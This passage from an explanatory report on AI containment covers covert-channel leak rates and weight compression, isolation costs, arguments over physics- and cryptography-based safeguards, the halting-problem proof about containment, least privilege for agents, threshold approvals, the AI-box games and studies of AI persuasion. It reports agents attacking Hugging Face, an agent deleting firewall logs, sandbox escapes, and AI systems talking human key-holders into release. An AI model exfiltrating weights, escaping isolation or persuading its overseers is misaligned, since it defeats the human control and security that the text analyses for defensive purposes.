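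To catch false answers, the companion paper suggests checking a random sample, chosen after the oracle has answered so that it cannot tell which answers matter. If a developer checks 1,000 answers and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 0.3%, since an oracle with a higher rate would pass less than one time in twenty. This is good evidence about honest mistakes, but an oracle that lied once in a million answers would pass 99.9% of the time, and it could save the lie for a question that mattered. The method also requires answers that the developer can check, but an oracle is most valuable for questions that people cannot answer themselves.

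Narrow answers may not be very useful either. Rinberg and colleagues gave a small Anthropic model, Haiku, problems in mathematics, science and programming. Haiku then asked a larger model, Opus, ten yes-or-no questions and revised its answers. Among the problems that Haiku had first got wrong and Opus could solve, Haiku now solved 23% to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. The 72% figure is based on only 12 problems.

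Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On school mathematics problems, it recovered 23% when Opus answered its questions and 19% when it answered them itself. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the figures were 7.9% and 6.5%. Opus also had the correct answer, which a real oracle would not have for an open question. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. A very narrow channel can therefore carry some help from a stronger model, though it did not carry much in this experiment.

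### How long a leak takes

Lampson's cheaper alternative, limiting the rate of a leak, protects some assets well and others not at all. The calculation is the one that gave 231 days in the earlier example. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, so at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, copying it out takes

8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

A covert channel that carries only 1 bit a second can leak a 256-bit key, such as one that unlocks encrypted files, in about four minutes.

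| Asset | 1 bit a second | 1 kilobit a second | 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key (256 bits) | 4 minutes | 0.3 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| One page of text (24,000 bits) | 7 hours | 24 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Program code (50 megabytes) | 13 years | 5 days | 7 minutes |
| Model weights (1 terabyte) | 250,000 years | 250 years | 93 days |

A rate limit can therefore make it impractical to steal large assets, such as the model's weights, but it does not protect small secrets, such as a password or a page explaining how the developer trained the model. It also does not prevent harm that needs only a short message, such as a command to another machine.

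For bulky assets, though, the guarantee is unusually strong. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The guarantee requires a physical limit that covers every way out, so the SL5 draft calls for hardware that caps the outgoing rate even if every other safeguard fails and nobody notices the theft.

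An attacker can still compress the weights, perhaps by much more than the factor of four assumed earlier. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief could compress weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. A factor of 16 would cut the 93 days to about six days, and a factor of 100 would cut it to 22 hours. They measured the factor of 16 on a small model, and the larger figures are extrapolations. A cautious developer would still set its limit using the larger figures, because compression methods may improve later.

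A low limit on outgoing data is hard to set for a public service, because its answers to customers also have to leave the data centre. Suppose a service sends out 500 gigabytes of text a day. A thief who used all of that capacity would be noticed, because every customer would be cut off. A thief who could hide in 5% of the traffic would get 25 gigabytes out a day. Stealing a terabyte would then take 40 days, or two and a half days if the thief compressed it by a factor of 16.

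The developer can also use compression. Rinberg and colleagues reduced a model's written answers to about 3% of their original size by having the model rewrite them briefly and then compressing the result. If the service could compress all its text this much, its daily traffic would fall to 15 gigabytes. The thief's 5% share would be 0.75 gigabytes a day, and stealing the compressed weights would take 83 days. Rinberg and colleagues tested rewriting only on mathematics and programming problems, and some customers would object to shortened answers.

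At least one major developer, Anthropic, uses limits of this kind. In May 2025 it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (limits on outgoing data) as part of its protections for Claude Opus 4. The controls also help detect theft, since unusual traffic can reveal an attempt in progress and security systems can then block it. Anthropic said it expected eventually to set the limits low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights before being caught, but it gave no figure for the rate. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining limits with a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request, so that a model cannot start sending data by itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger sandboxes and more network isolation but does not mention a rate limit.

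### The price of isolation

A model's output can do good or harm only if somebody uses it, and every use requires an opening in the isolation. Suppose the company with the research model wants it to write and test software. The model's code needs packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that programmers usually download from the internet. Each request for a package is also an outgoing message, and each package could bring an attack in. The company can keep its own copy of the packages it has approved, which closes the outgoing path, but then an employee has to check every update. When the model finishes, somebody reviews the code and adds it to a product. The code then runs outside the isolated network, and its safety depends on that review.

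The SL5 draft shows how demanding isolation can be. Staff would hold all incoming data in a separate area until automated checks and human reviewers had cleared it, although the draft acknowledges that reliably detecting malicious data is still an unsolved research problem. Computers with access to the weights would sit in inner enclosures with strict limits on outgoing data, and any larger transfer between enclosures would travel on encrypted disks. A developer that trains one model across several sites might have to send each day's results by courier or stop training that way. The draft also assumes that the weights are much larger than the output people need. If they were not, a rate limit strict enough to keep the weights from leaving would also block useful output.

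Babcock and colleagues sorted safeguards by how much they add to expenses or reduce the AI system's usefulness. Light containment, such as an ordinary virtual machine or firewall, is cheap enough for anyone. Medium containment adds noticeable costs, such as specialized hardware or constant outside supervision. Heavy containment, such as a yes-or-no oracle, makes the system much less useful. They predicted that developers in a race would refuse heavy containment because it would put them behind their competitors, and they doubted that light containment would hold a superintelligence. They therefore saw containment as a way to test systems while researchers worked on making them safe by design, rather than as a permanent solution.

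OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly fits that prediction. The company accepted more than light containment, but it took on much of the expense and delay only after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each remaining workload separately. The new network controls are meant to stop a single compromised program or service from opening a path to the internet. OpenAI said the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on August 18 a significant number of workloads involving Astra still did not meet the new standard.

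## What mathematics and physics guarantee against a superior intelligence

Some of the limits in the last section apply however capable the AI system is. For example, no system can send a terabyte quickly over a slow link. Two published arguments disagree, at least on the surface, about how much of a defence can rest on such limits. One is a hypothesis that they make practical security against a superintelligence feasible, and the other is a proof that no general procedure can contain one.

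### The hypothesis that some limits are enough

Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) argue in the RAND paper *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that a superintelligence still has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build safeguards on those limits. They conclude that security could be good enough in practice, though not perfect, and they present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

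The paper describes a secure system in terms that security engineers already use, including "threat model" in the sense described earlier. A primitive is a basic building block based on mathematics or physics, such as a cipher (a method of scrambling text) or a source of random numbers. A protocol sets out how people and machines combine primitives, for example who sends what and when they destroy a key. Practices keep the protocol usable in the real world, for instance by specifying who may open the safe that holds the key. A perfect cipher does not protect the system if the protocol reuses a key that it should have destroyed, or if somebody leaves the safe open.

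It is hard to dispute that some things would be unpredictable even to a superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that quantum physics leaves some uncertainty in the motion of atoms, which in a chaotic system can soon grow large enough to make visible motion unpredictable. Scientific American describes a more general proof by David Wolpert that any device making inferences from inside a universe will face some quantities it cannot work out, even with unlimited computing power.

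However, these limits may be very far away. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could multiply effective computing power by about 10¹², and better chips by about 10⁶. Most limits also don't help a defender. For example, an AI system that cannot forecast the weather two months ahead can still copy a password. A limit protects an asset only if it blocks every route to the asset, so a defender has to check this separately for each safeguard.

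### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their hypothesis with a story. Alice wants to send Bob a secret message, and an AI adversary called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan becomes more capable as the story goes on, and the defenders add a safeguard each time.

At first, AIvan can find keys that Alice and Bob have stored. They move the keys offline, so AIvan needs access to a physical object. They then add Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that stops radio leaks.

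AIvan might also solve the mathematical problem the encryption depends on. A large quantum computer, for instance, could quickly find the prime factors of very large numbers, which would break much of the encryption used on the internet. Alice and Bob therefore adopt post-quantum algorithms, which rely on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently even on a quantum computer.

By the end of the story, AIvan may have invented new physics. The defenders stop relying on hard problems and use a one-time pad, a list of truly random numbers as long as the message, which they use only once.

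### Why unlimited computing does not break a one-time pad

Suppose Alice wants to send the word WAIT. She numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds the next four numbers on her pad, which are 5, 17, 3 and 20. Whenever she passes Z, she starts again at A. The result is BRLN. Bob has a copy of the pad, so he subtracts the same numbers and reads WAIT.

AIvan sees BRLN and has enough computing power to try every possible pad. The pad 5, 17, 3, 20 turns it into WAIT, but the pad 15, 3, 16, 9 turns it into MOVE. There is exactly one pad for each of the 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter messages, and all the pads are equally likely.

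Say AIvan already believed that the message was WAIT with a probability of 70% and MOVE with a probability of 30%. The chance of seeing BRLN is 1/456,976 in either case. By Bayes' rule, the probability of WAIT after seeing BRLN is

(0.7 × 1/456,976) / (0.7 × 1/456,976 + 0.3 × 1/456,976) = 0.7.

AIvan has learned nothing except the length of the message. More computing power would not help, because BRLN contains no further information to find.

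The proof assumes that the pad is random, secret and never reused. If Alice encrypts two messages with the same numbers, AIvan can subtract one encrypted message from the other. The pad cancels out, which leaves the difference between the two original messages, and that may be enough to work out both. If she produces the numbers with an ordinary computer program instead of a random physical process, AIvan may be able to work out the program's starting state and reproduce the whole pad.

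The proof also covers only confidentiality. AIvan can still block the message or change it. If it correctly guesses that the message is WAIT, it can replace BRLN with RFYY, which Bob will read as MOVE. Alice and Bob can detect nearly all such changes if they add a check value based on further random numbers, and this also works against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

The same arithmetic can divide a secret between two people. If one employee keeps the pad and another keeps BRLN, neither employee alone can learn anything about the word WAIT. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest shared-secret schemes, and rules that require several people to authorize an action, in case AIvan tries to persuade someone to help it.

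### What ordinary encryption relies on

One-time pads are inconvenient because Alice has to deliver a random key as long as all the text she will ever want to encrypt. Ordinary encryption uses a short key for any amount of text. The simplest version adds the same number to every letter, so with a key of 5, WAIT becomes BFNY. AIvan can try all 26 keys, and only one gives an English word.

Modern ciphers are much stronger than this, but they have the same weakness in principle. A typical key has 128 bits, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible keys. For all but very short messages, almost certainly only one of these keys produces readable text. The scrambled text therefore contains enough information to identify the key, and the message is protected only by the amount of work needed to find it.

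That work can be immense. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ keys a second would need

3.4 × 10³⁸ / 10¹⁸ = 3.4 × 10²⁰ seconds, or about 11 trillion years,

to try them all. Chips a million times better would reduce this to 11 million years. If a discovery in software then made the search 10¹² times faster as well, it would take less than six minutes. (Forethought's software estimate is about AI and not about searching for keys, so this is only an illustration.) Doubling the key to 256 bits would bring the time back up to about 4 × 10³³ years.

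A defender can therefore easily stay ahead of faster machines by using longer keys. The greater danger is a shortcut that avoids the search, and nobody has proved that none exists. This is related to the open problem of whether P equals NP, which is roughly whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Most experts think P does not equal NP. But even a proof of this would not be enough for cryptography, because it would show only that some cases of certain problems are hard, and a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every randomly chosen key.

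### What a side channel does to both

A side channel is an unintended source of information about a secret, such as the time a calculation takes. Unlike the covert channels of the last section, it does not need a sender who wants to communicate.

A lock with an eight-digit code has 100 million possible codes, but that number doesn't protect it if the lock checks the digits in order and stops at the first wrong one. Someone who can measure the delay can then find each digit separately, with at most ten tries for each, or 80 in total.

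A side channel that reveals the key defeats both ordinary encryption and the one-time pad, but it does more damage to ordinary encryption. Even a slow leak soon reveals a whole 128-bit key, and AIvan can then read everything Alice has encrypted with it. With a one-time pad, each leaked number exposes only one letter.

A side channel can also reveal the message itself, since Alice has to type it and Bob has to read it. Similarly, AI developers can encrypt the stored copy of a model's weights, but the processor needs the decrypted weights to run the model. Encryption therefore protects backups and transfers much better than it protects a model in use.

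### Whether hard problems limit an AI system

Some sceptics argue from the mathematics of computationally hard problems that AI systems cannot become overwhelmingly powerful. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, sets out this argument and argues against it.

In one version of the argument, the writer Ramez Naam supposes that the effort of designing an intelligence grows with the square of the intelligence designed. An AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the system that designed it, so progress would stall. Gwern replies that the system could copy itself with little effort, which would give a successor at 100% of its level, and that it could also obtain more computers.

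Gwern's broader objection is that results about complexity usually concern methods that give an exact answer in every case, including the worst, while in practice an approximate answer or a method that works only in some cases is often enough. For example, nobody knows a method that quickly solves every large case of the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Yet programs have found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 cities, and a route through another set of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that even when a problem is hard in general, an AI system may exploit a regularity in a particular case or find a way to avoid the problem.

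These objections are strong against Naam's argument but much weaker when applied to encryption. A delivery company can use a route that is almost the shortest, but an almost correct key is normally useless. The company's map also has regularities that a program can exploit, whereas cryptographers look for problems whose randomly chosen cases are hard.

A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* accepts that some ciphers would probably withstand a superintelligence, but questions whether this matters, because a superintelligence might physically take apart the computer and its owner. The example is extreme, but it shows that a strong cipher only stops an attacker from breaking the encryption, not from getting the secret some other way.

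### Safeguards that people have already beaten

Security engineers have long known that attackers usually bypass the mathematics. Gwern lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, many of them known from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Without needing a theoretical breakthrough, the agency intercepted computers in the post and added hardware to them, tapped the private links between data centres, and arranged for security software to contain weaknesses.

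*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, argues that attackers can defeat the safeguards RAND considers promising. The Stuxnet malware has already crossed an air gap, an attacker who manipulates people can get past a Faraday cage or a cipher, and a limit on bandwidth fails if the attacker needs to send very little. RAND suggests that many existing safeguards against people "might be sufficient to also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI agent". The commentary rejects this because people with ordinary human intelligence have already defeated many of those safeguards.

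This is a good objection to relying on existing safeguards, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, because these attacks exploited protocols and practices, which engineers can improve. They did not break a law of physics or disprove a theorem. But a secure system also needs its protocols and practices to work, and no theorem guarantees that they will.

The commentary also objects that hardening may take years, because defenders have to re-evaluate their security repeatedly, and AI systems might improve too fast for defenders to keep up. RAND seems to share at least part of this worry. Its *Planning and Preparedness* reports a common finding among its researchers that people must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. The disagreement is mostly about whether there will be enough time.

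What mathematics and physics can guarantee depends on how much has to be protected, and a developer with a few data centres has much less to protect than a whole society. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) applies the RAND hypothesis to society as a whole. He proposes, for example, that autonomous robots should stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic authorization from human-controlled equipment, and that people should be able to physically shut down large power stations. He wants experts to list every such condition for keeping a loss of control recoverable, but says it is unclear which organizations could manage so large a project.

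### Cost, delay and detection

Vermeer and Heitzenrater aim to make each of AIvan's attacks take more time, computing power or energy, and to increase the chance that the defenders notice. They do not claim that AIvan can never win. Gruetzemacher describes the strategy as removing the attacks that are certain to work, so that the AI system has to use ones that may fail.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this depends on detection. Suppose that each attempt by AIvan has a 1% chance of success and a 4% chance that the defenders notice and stop it for good. Otherwise nothing changes and AIvan tries again. The probability that it succeeds before they stop it is

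0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 20%.

If the defenders notice 19% of attempts instead, the figure falls to 5%. If they never notice, AIvan will succeed eventually, after 100 attempts on average. Defenses that slow an attack or make it use more resources are therefore useful mainly because they give the defenders time to detect it and respond.

The commentary quotes RAND's conclusion that AIvan's chance "can be reliably made into a vanishingly small chance of success", but expresses uncertainty about it. In this example, reducing AIvan's overall chance to one in a thousand would require detection to be 999 times as likely as success on every attempt. AIvan can also choose the kind of attack with the best odds, so the defenders need a high ratio of detection to success for every kind, including any they have not thought of.

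Some attacks also leave nothing to detect. AIvan could record an encrypted message today and spend years trying to decrypt it on its own computers. Alice and Bob could not protect the message later, because AIvan would already have a copy. The one-time pad is most worth its inconvenience for secrets that must be kept that long.

### The proof from the halting problem

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Its proof uses the halting problem, the problem of finding a single method that can determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

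Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had written a perfect stop-checker. We could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When the contrary program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is not perfect.

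Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligence as a program that takes the state of the world as input and acts on the world through its output. They call it containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise lets it act. That strategy needs a harm-checker, a procedure that always finishes and correctly decides whether a given program will do harm on a given input.

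The proof shows that a perfect harm-checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program and input. Call the program T.
2. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it cannot affect anybody, and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
4. A perfect harm-checker applied to the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
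5. No method can do this for every T, so there is no perfect harm-checker.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Mathematicians have looked for one since the eighteenth century without finding one or proving that none exists. The new program would do harm only if such a number exists, so a perfect harm-checker would have to settle the question.

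To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program a computer can run and that it can take harmful actions. They also cite Rice's theorem, which extends the result to practically any question about what programs do, so no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent.

### How far the proof reaches

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. A developer has one particular system to assess, and some programs can be assessed without a general method. For example, anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will stop.

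Alfonseca and colleagues note that engineers already prove some programs correct by restricting what the programs may do, for instance in train scheduling, but they argue that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics or climate change. Their argument is plausible for a system with free access to the world, but less convincing for one that only proposes a train timetable, because a separate and much simpler program can check the timetable for collisions.

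Busy beavers show how quickly analysis becomes difficult. A busy beaver is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size on a very simple kind of computer. The record-holder with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps. Mathematicians had not settled the behaviour of about 40 other five-state programs until an online collaboration did so in 2024. So a problem with no general solution can still have an answer in each particular case, though finding it may take enormous work even for tiny programs.

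A safeguard can also refuse every action that it cannot prove harmless. The theorem's definition of containment requires the safeguard to allow every harmless action, but a cautious developer can drop that requirement. The safeguard's only mistakes will then be unnecessary refusals. Alfonseca and colleagues are right that even in the best case there will be some small error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but the theorem does not require any of those errors to be dangerous.

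Such a safeguard can be too restrictive to be useful. One that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, and one that could approve only a few trivial actions would be nearly as useless. The safeguard also needs a precise definition of harm and a reliable account of an action's consequences. Nobody has either for an AI system that advises millions of people. In practice, this is probably a bigger obstacle than the halting problem, since it would remain even if every program were sure to stop within an hour.

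The proof does not apply to physical isolation, which does not depend on predicting what a system will do. A disconnected cable blocks harmful and harmless messages alike. Alfonseca and colleagues begin their argument by supposing that people have already contained a superintelligence perfectly and want to test whether they can safely let it out. Their theorem is about the decision to release it, so the paper's title is a stronger claim than the one they prove.

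Anyone who uses an AI system's output has to judge whether it is harmful, and no checker can make that judgment correctly every time. Never looking at the output would avoid the problem, but *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, an online discussion of using encryption to confine an AI system, includes the question of why anyone would run a system whose output they can never see.

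Alfonseca and colleagues compare the situation with smartphones. Nobody can prove that opening an app will not lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day without worrying about it. They doubt that this confidence carries over to a superintelligence, and they have a good reason to, since a superintelligence might cause harm deliberately rather than by accident.

The two arguments are compatible, because Alfonseca and colleagues establish that no program can correctly evaluate every other program, while Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose barriers that work without evaluating programs. The one-time pad is one such barrier that can withstand unlimited computing power, although this does not establish that a whole system built from such barriers would hold. For the company with the research model, mathematics and physics can protect encrypted backups and limit how much data leaves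 the building. They help much less with the code that the model writes, because the company wants that code to leave the building and have effects.

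## Limiting permissions and requiring human approval

The company cannot completely isolate its research model, so it must decide which files, tools and machines the model may use and which actions need a person's approval. Companies have long made the same decisions about employees and ordinary software.

### Least privilege

When someone tries to open a file or make a payment, a well-designed computer system makes two checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, for example with a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization determines whether they are allowed to do it. A bank card and PIN authenticate a customer, and authorization stops her from withdrawing money from someone else's account.

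Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. For example, a payroll clerk can read salaries but not medical records. This limits the damage from a stolen password, a careless mistake or a dishonest clerk, without anyone having to predict which will happen. Separation of duties, the earlier rule that a sensitive action needs two people, often works by dividing permissions. One employee can add a supplier and another can pay suppliers, but nobody can do both.

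*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, applies least privilege to AI agents. It describes an agent that installs software updates and has permission to change files throughout the system. A malicious employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. If the agent could change only the folders that hold programs, the deletion would fail however the employee worded the request.

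### Why engineers want the rules outside the model

A developer can also train or instruct a model not to do something. Security engineers do not count this as access control, because a model's response can vary with the wording of a request and other text it has just read, whereas an authorization check depends only on who is making the request and what they want to do. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, said that "guardrails are etiquette, and access control is law" in TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*.

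Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, gives the example in SC Media of an agent that reconciles invoices. The agent may read the records and propose corrections, but it should need separate authorization to change a supplier's bank details or issue a payment, even if it concludes that this would resolve a discrepancy.

Suppose training makes the agent refuse to make improper payments 99.9% of the time, and it has 10,000 opportunities a year to make one. It will make about ten improper payments a year. If the payment system requires a credential that the agent does not have, it will make none unless it finds a way around the system. Training is still worthwhile because it reduces how often the agent looks for a way around.

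The external check has to cover every program that acts on the agent's output. Karliner's company studied seven sandbox escapes involving popular coding tools, in which trusted software outside the sandbox interacted with a restricted agent. If a trusted program runs whatever an agent writes, the agent effectively has that program's permissions as well as its own.

### Neither a user nor a service account

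Most organizations have user accounts for people and service accounts for programs. A program such as a nightly backup does the same few things every day, so an administrator can list the access it needs. Lee argues that an agent fits neither category, and compares it to a brilliant intern with no instinct for boundaries.

An agent chooses its own actions, as a person does, so nobody can list them all in advance. It is also software, so it can run as many copies and start other agents to help it. If an agent uses an employee's account, it can reach everything the employee can, and the logs do not show whether the employee or the agent acted. If 50 agents share a service account, an investigator cannot tell which one acted, and anyone who steals the account's key gets the access of all 50.

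The proposed remedy is to give each agent its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends separate cryptographic keys for each agent and a register that lets the organization refuse any agent not listed. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, also proposes linking each agent to the person it acts for. This would help with the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone who lacks a permission gets a program that has it to act for them. The employee who wanted the firewall logs deleted used the agent in this way, and a system that checked the employee's permissions as well as the agent's would have blocked the request.

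Agents should also have short-lived credentials. A key stolen at a random moment will work for another six months on average if it lasts a year, but for only seven and a half minutes if it lasts 15. The Directorate recommends credentials that expire when the job ends, and a new authorization check at every request, since a decision made when the agent started may be out of date. However, short-lived credentials do little to restrain the agent itself, which can do a great deal in 15 minutes and gets new credentials for as long as the job continues.

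Official standards in this area are still at an early stage. NIST took comments on its concept paper until April 2, 2026, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses. One of NIST's questions was how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

### How much access a useful agent needs

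That question is hard because agents are most useful when they work out for themselves how to do a task. Suppose an agent has to find a fault in software that a company keeps in 400 code repositories. It will need only three of them, but nobody knows which three until it has found the fault. Letting it read all 400 gives it far more access than it needs, but if it has to request access to each one, it will spend much of its time waiting for a person to answer.

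One compromise is to let the agent read widely but change very little. Similarly, Karliner says an agent's freedom to choose a method can be broad, but its permission to use systems or take consequential actions should be narrow. But reading can do harm too. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several sources. For instance, an agent might work out from the office calendar and travel bookings that the company plans to buy a competitor, even if neither source mentions the plan.

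Permissions also describe behaviour only crudely, which *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) calls an "abstraction mismatch". Permission to send email covers both a meeting invitation and a lie to a customer. If an agent's job includes email, the company has to rely on the agent's training to prevent such lies, or on someone who checks the messages before they go out.

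The Directorate advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. This is sensible for most organizations, but an AI developer wants its agents to work on its research, which is among its most sensitive material. A developer that rejects the advice must accept wider permissions or ask people to approve more of the agents' actions.

### Dividing an approval among several people

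A company can require two people to approve a dangerous action, or any three of five designated people. Software can enforce such a rule, but a capable model might find a flaw in the software. If the action requires a secret, such as the key to an encrypted backup, mathematics can enforce the rule instead. The one-time pad in the last section divided a secret between two employees, but if either lost their half, the secret could not be recovered. Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids this problem.

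Suppose the secret is the number 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

y = 7 + 3x.

It gives the first key-holder the height of the line at x = 1, which is 10. The second gets the height at x = 2, which is 13, and the third gets 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find its height at x = 0, which is the secret. One key-holder has only one point, and lines through that point can have any height at x = 0. For a three-of-five rule, the company uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Real schemes use arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock, so that too few shares reveal nothing even to an adversary with unlimited computing power.

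This protection ends once the key-holders combine their shares, because the computer that does it then holds the whole secret. It also does not stop the model from persuading the key-holders. Suppose that each of the five has an independent 10% chance of being persuaded. A single approver would fail 10% of the time. A three-of-five rule fails if the model persuades three, four or all five, which has a probability of

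10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Requiring all five would reduce this to one in 100,000, but then one key-holder on holiday could block every decision.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater add that an AI system relying on persuasion risks detection. If every key-holder who refuses also reports the attempt, and the report ends it, the system has to persuade three people in a row. The probability of that is 0.1³, or 0.1%.

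These figures assume that the key-holders fail independently, which is doubtful if one argument could work on all of them. Suppose the model finds such an argument 5% of the time, and otherwise has a 5.3% chance of persuading each key-holder independently. Each key-holder still gives in about 10% of the time, but the three-of-five rule fails about 5% of the time instead of 0.9%.

The 10% may also be too low. If a model can persuade each key-holder 70% of the time, a three-of-five rule fails 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single approver. A majority rule helps only if each key-holder is more likely to refuse than to agree.

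### The AI-box experiments

The best-known evidence on whether an AI system could persuade a guard to release it comes from the five games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI system. He wrote down the rules after the second game and says he had followed his side of them in both games. The players talked by text for at least two hours. The volunteer, called the gatekeeper, could refuse to release the AI system for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. Yudkowsky could not offer real money, and a release counted only if it was voluntary.

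He won the first two games, in March and July 2002, when he stood to lose $10 and $20. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first of these, lost the other two and then stopped.

Three wins in five games are consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%. The players also agreed to keep the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge whether the same arguments would work on a trained employee. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have since played under varying rules. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one game that Tuxedage played as the gatekeeper and one as the AI system, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a gatekeeper's account. These reports cannot be used to estimate a success rate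 either, because people are more likely to write about surprising results.

If the players reported the outcomes honestly, the games show that someone who is confident of refusing can still change their mind during a conversation. The games did not test a three-of-five rule, because Yudkowsky's rules allowed only one gatekeeper. He suggested versions with a committee but left others to try them.

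### Controlled experiments on persuasion

Much better evidence now exists on how persuasive AI systems are. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

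In most groups of human persuaders, the best performers won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models still moved opinions further than every human group did, with an average shift of about 13 points compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
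| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among participants who opposed the proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

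The AI models' advantage seems to come mostly from how much information they give. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of that partner's claims were false.

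The company cannot use these results to choose a figure to replace 10%. The participants had no duty to refuse and little to lose, whereas a key-holder would know that the request came from an AI system and that agreeing might be dangerous. Shifting someone's view of a policy by 13 points is also much easier than getting them to break a security rule. The effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later, but this fading would not undo an irreversible action that a key-holder had already approved.

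The experiments are more useful for designing the approval process. The AI models had a clear lead in 45 of the 49 groups of participants, so key-holders from different backgrounds may not fail independently. The lead was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the topic well, which is a reason to choose experts. The company could also limit the model to one short written request, with no conversation afterwards. However, short, slow messages only brought the AI models down to the level of expert humans, and a more capable system might do better than that with 50 words.

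### Tired, busy and outmatched approvers

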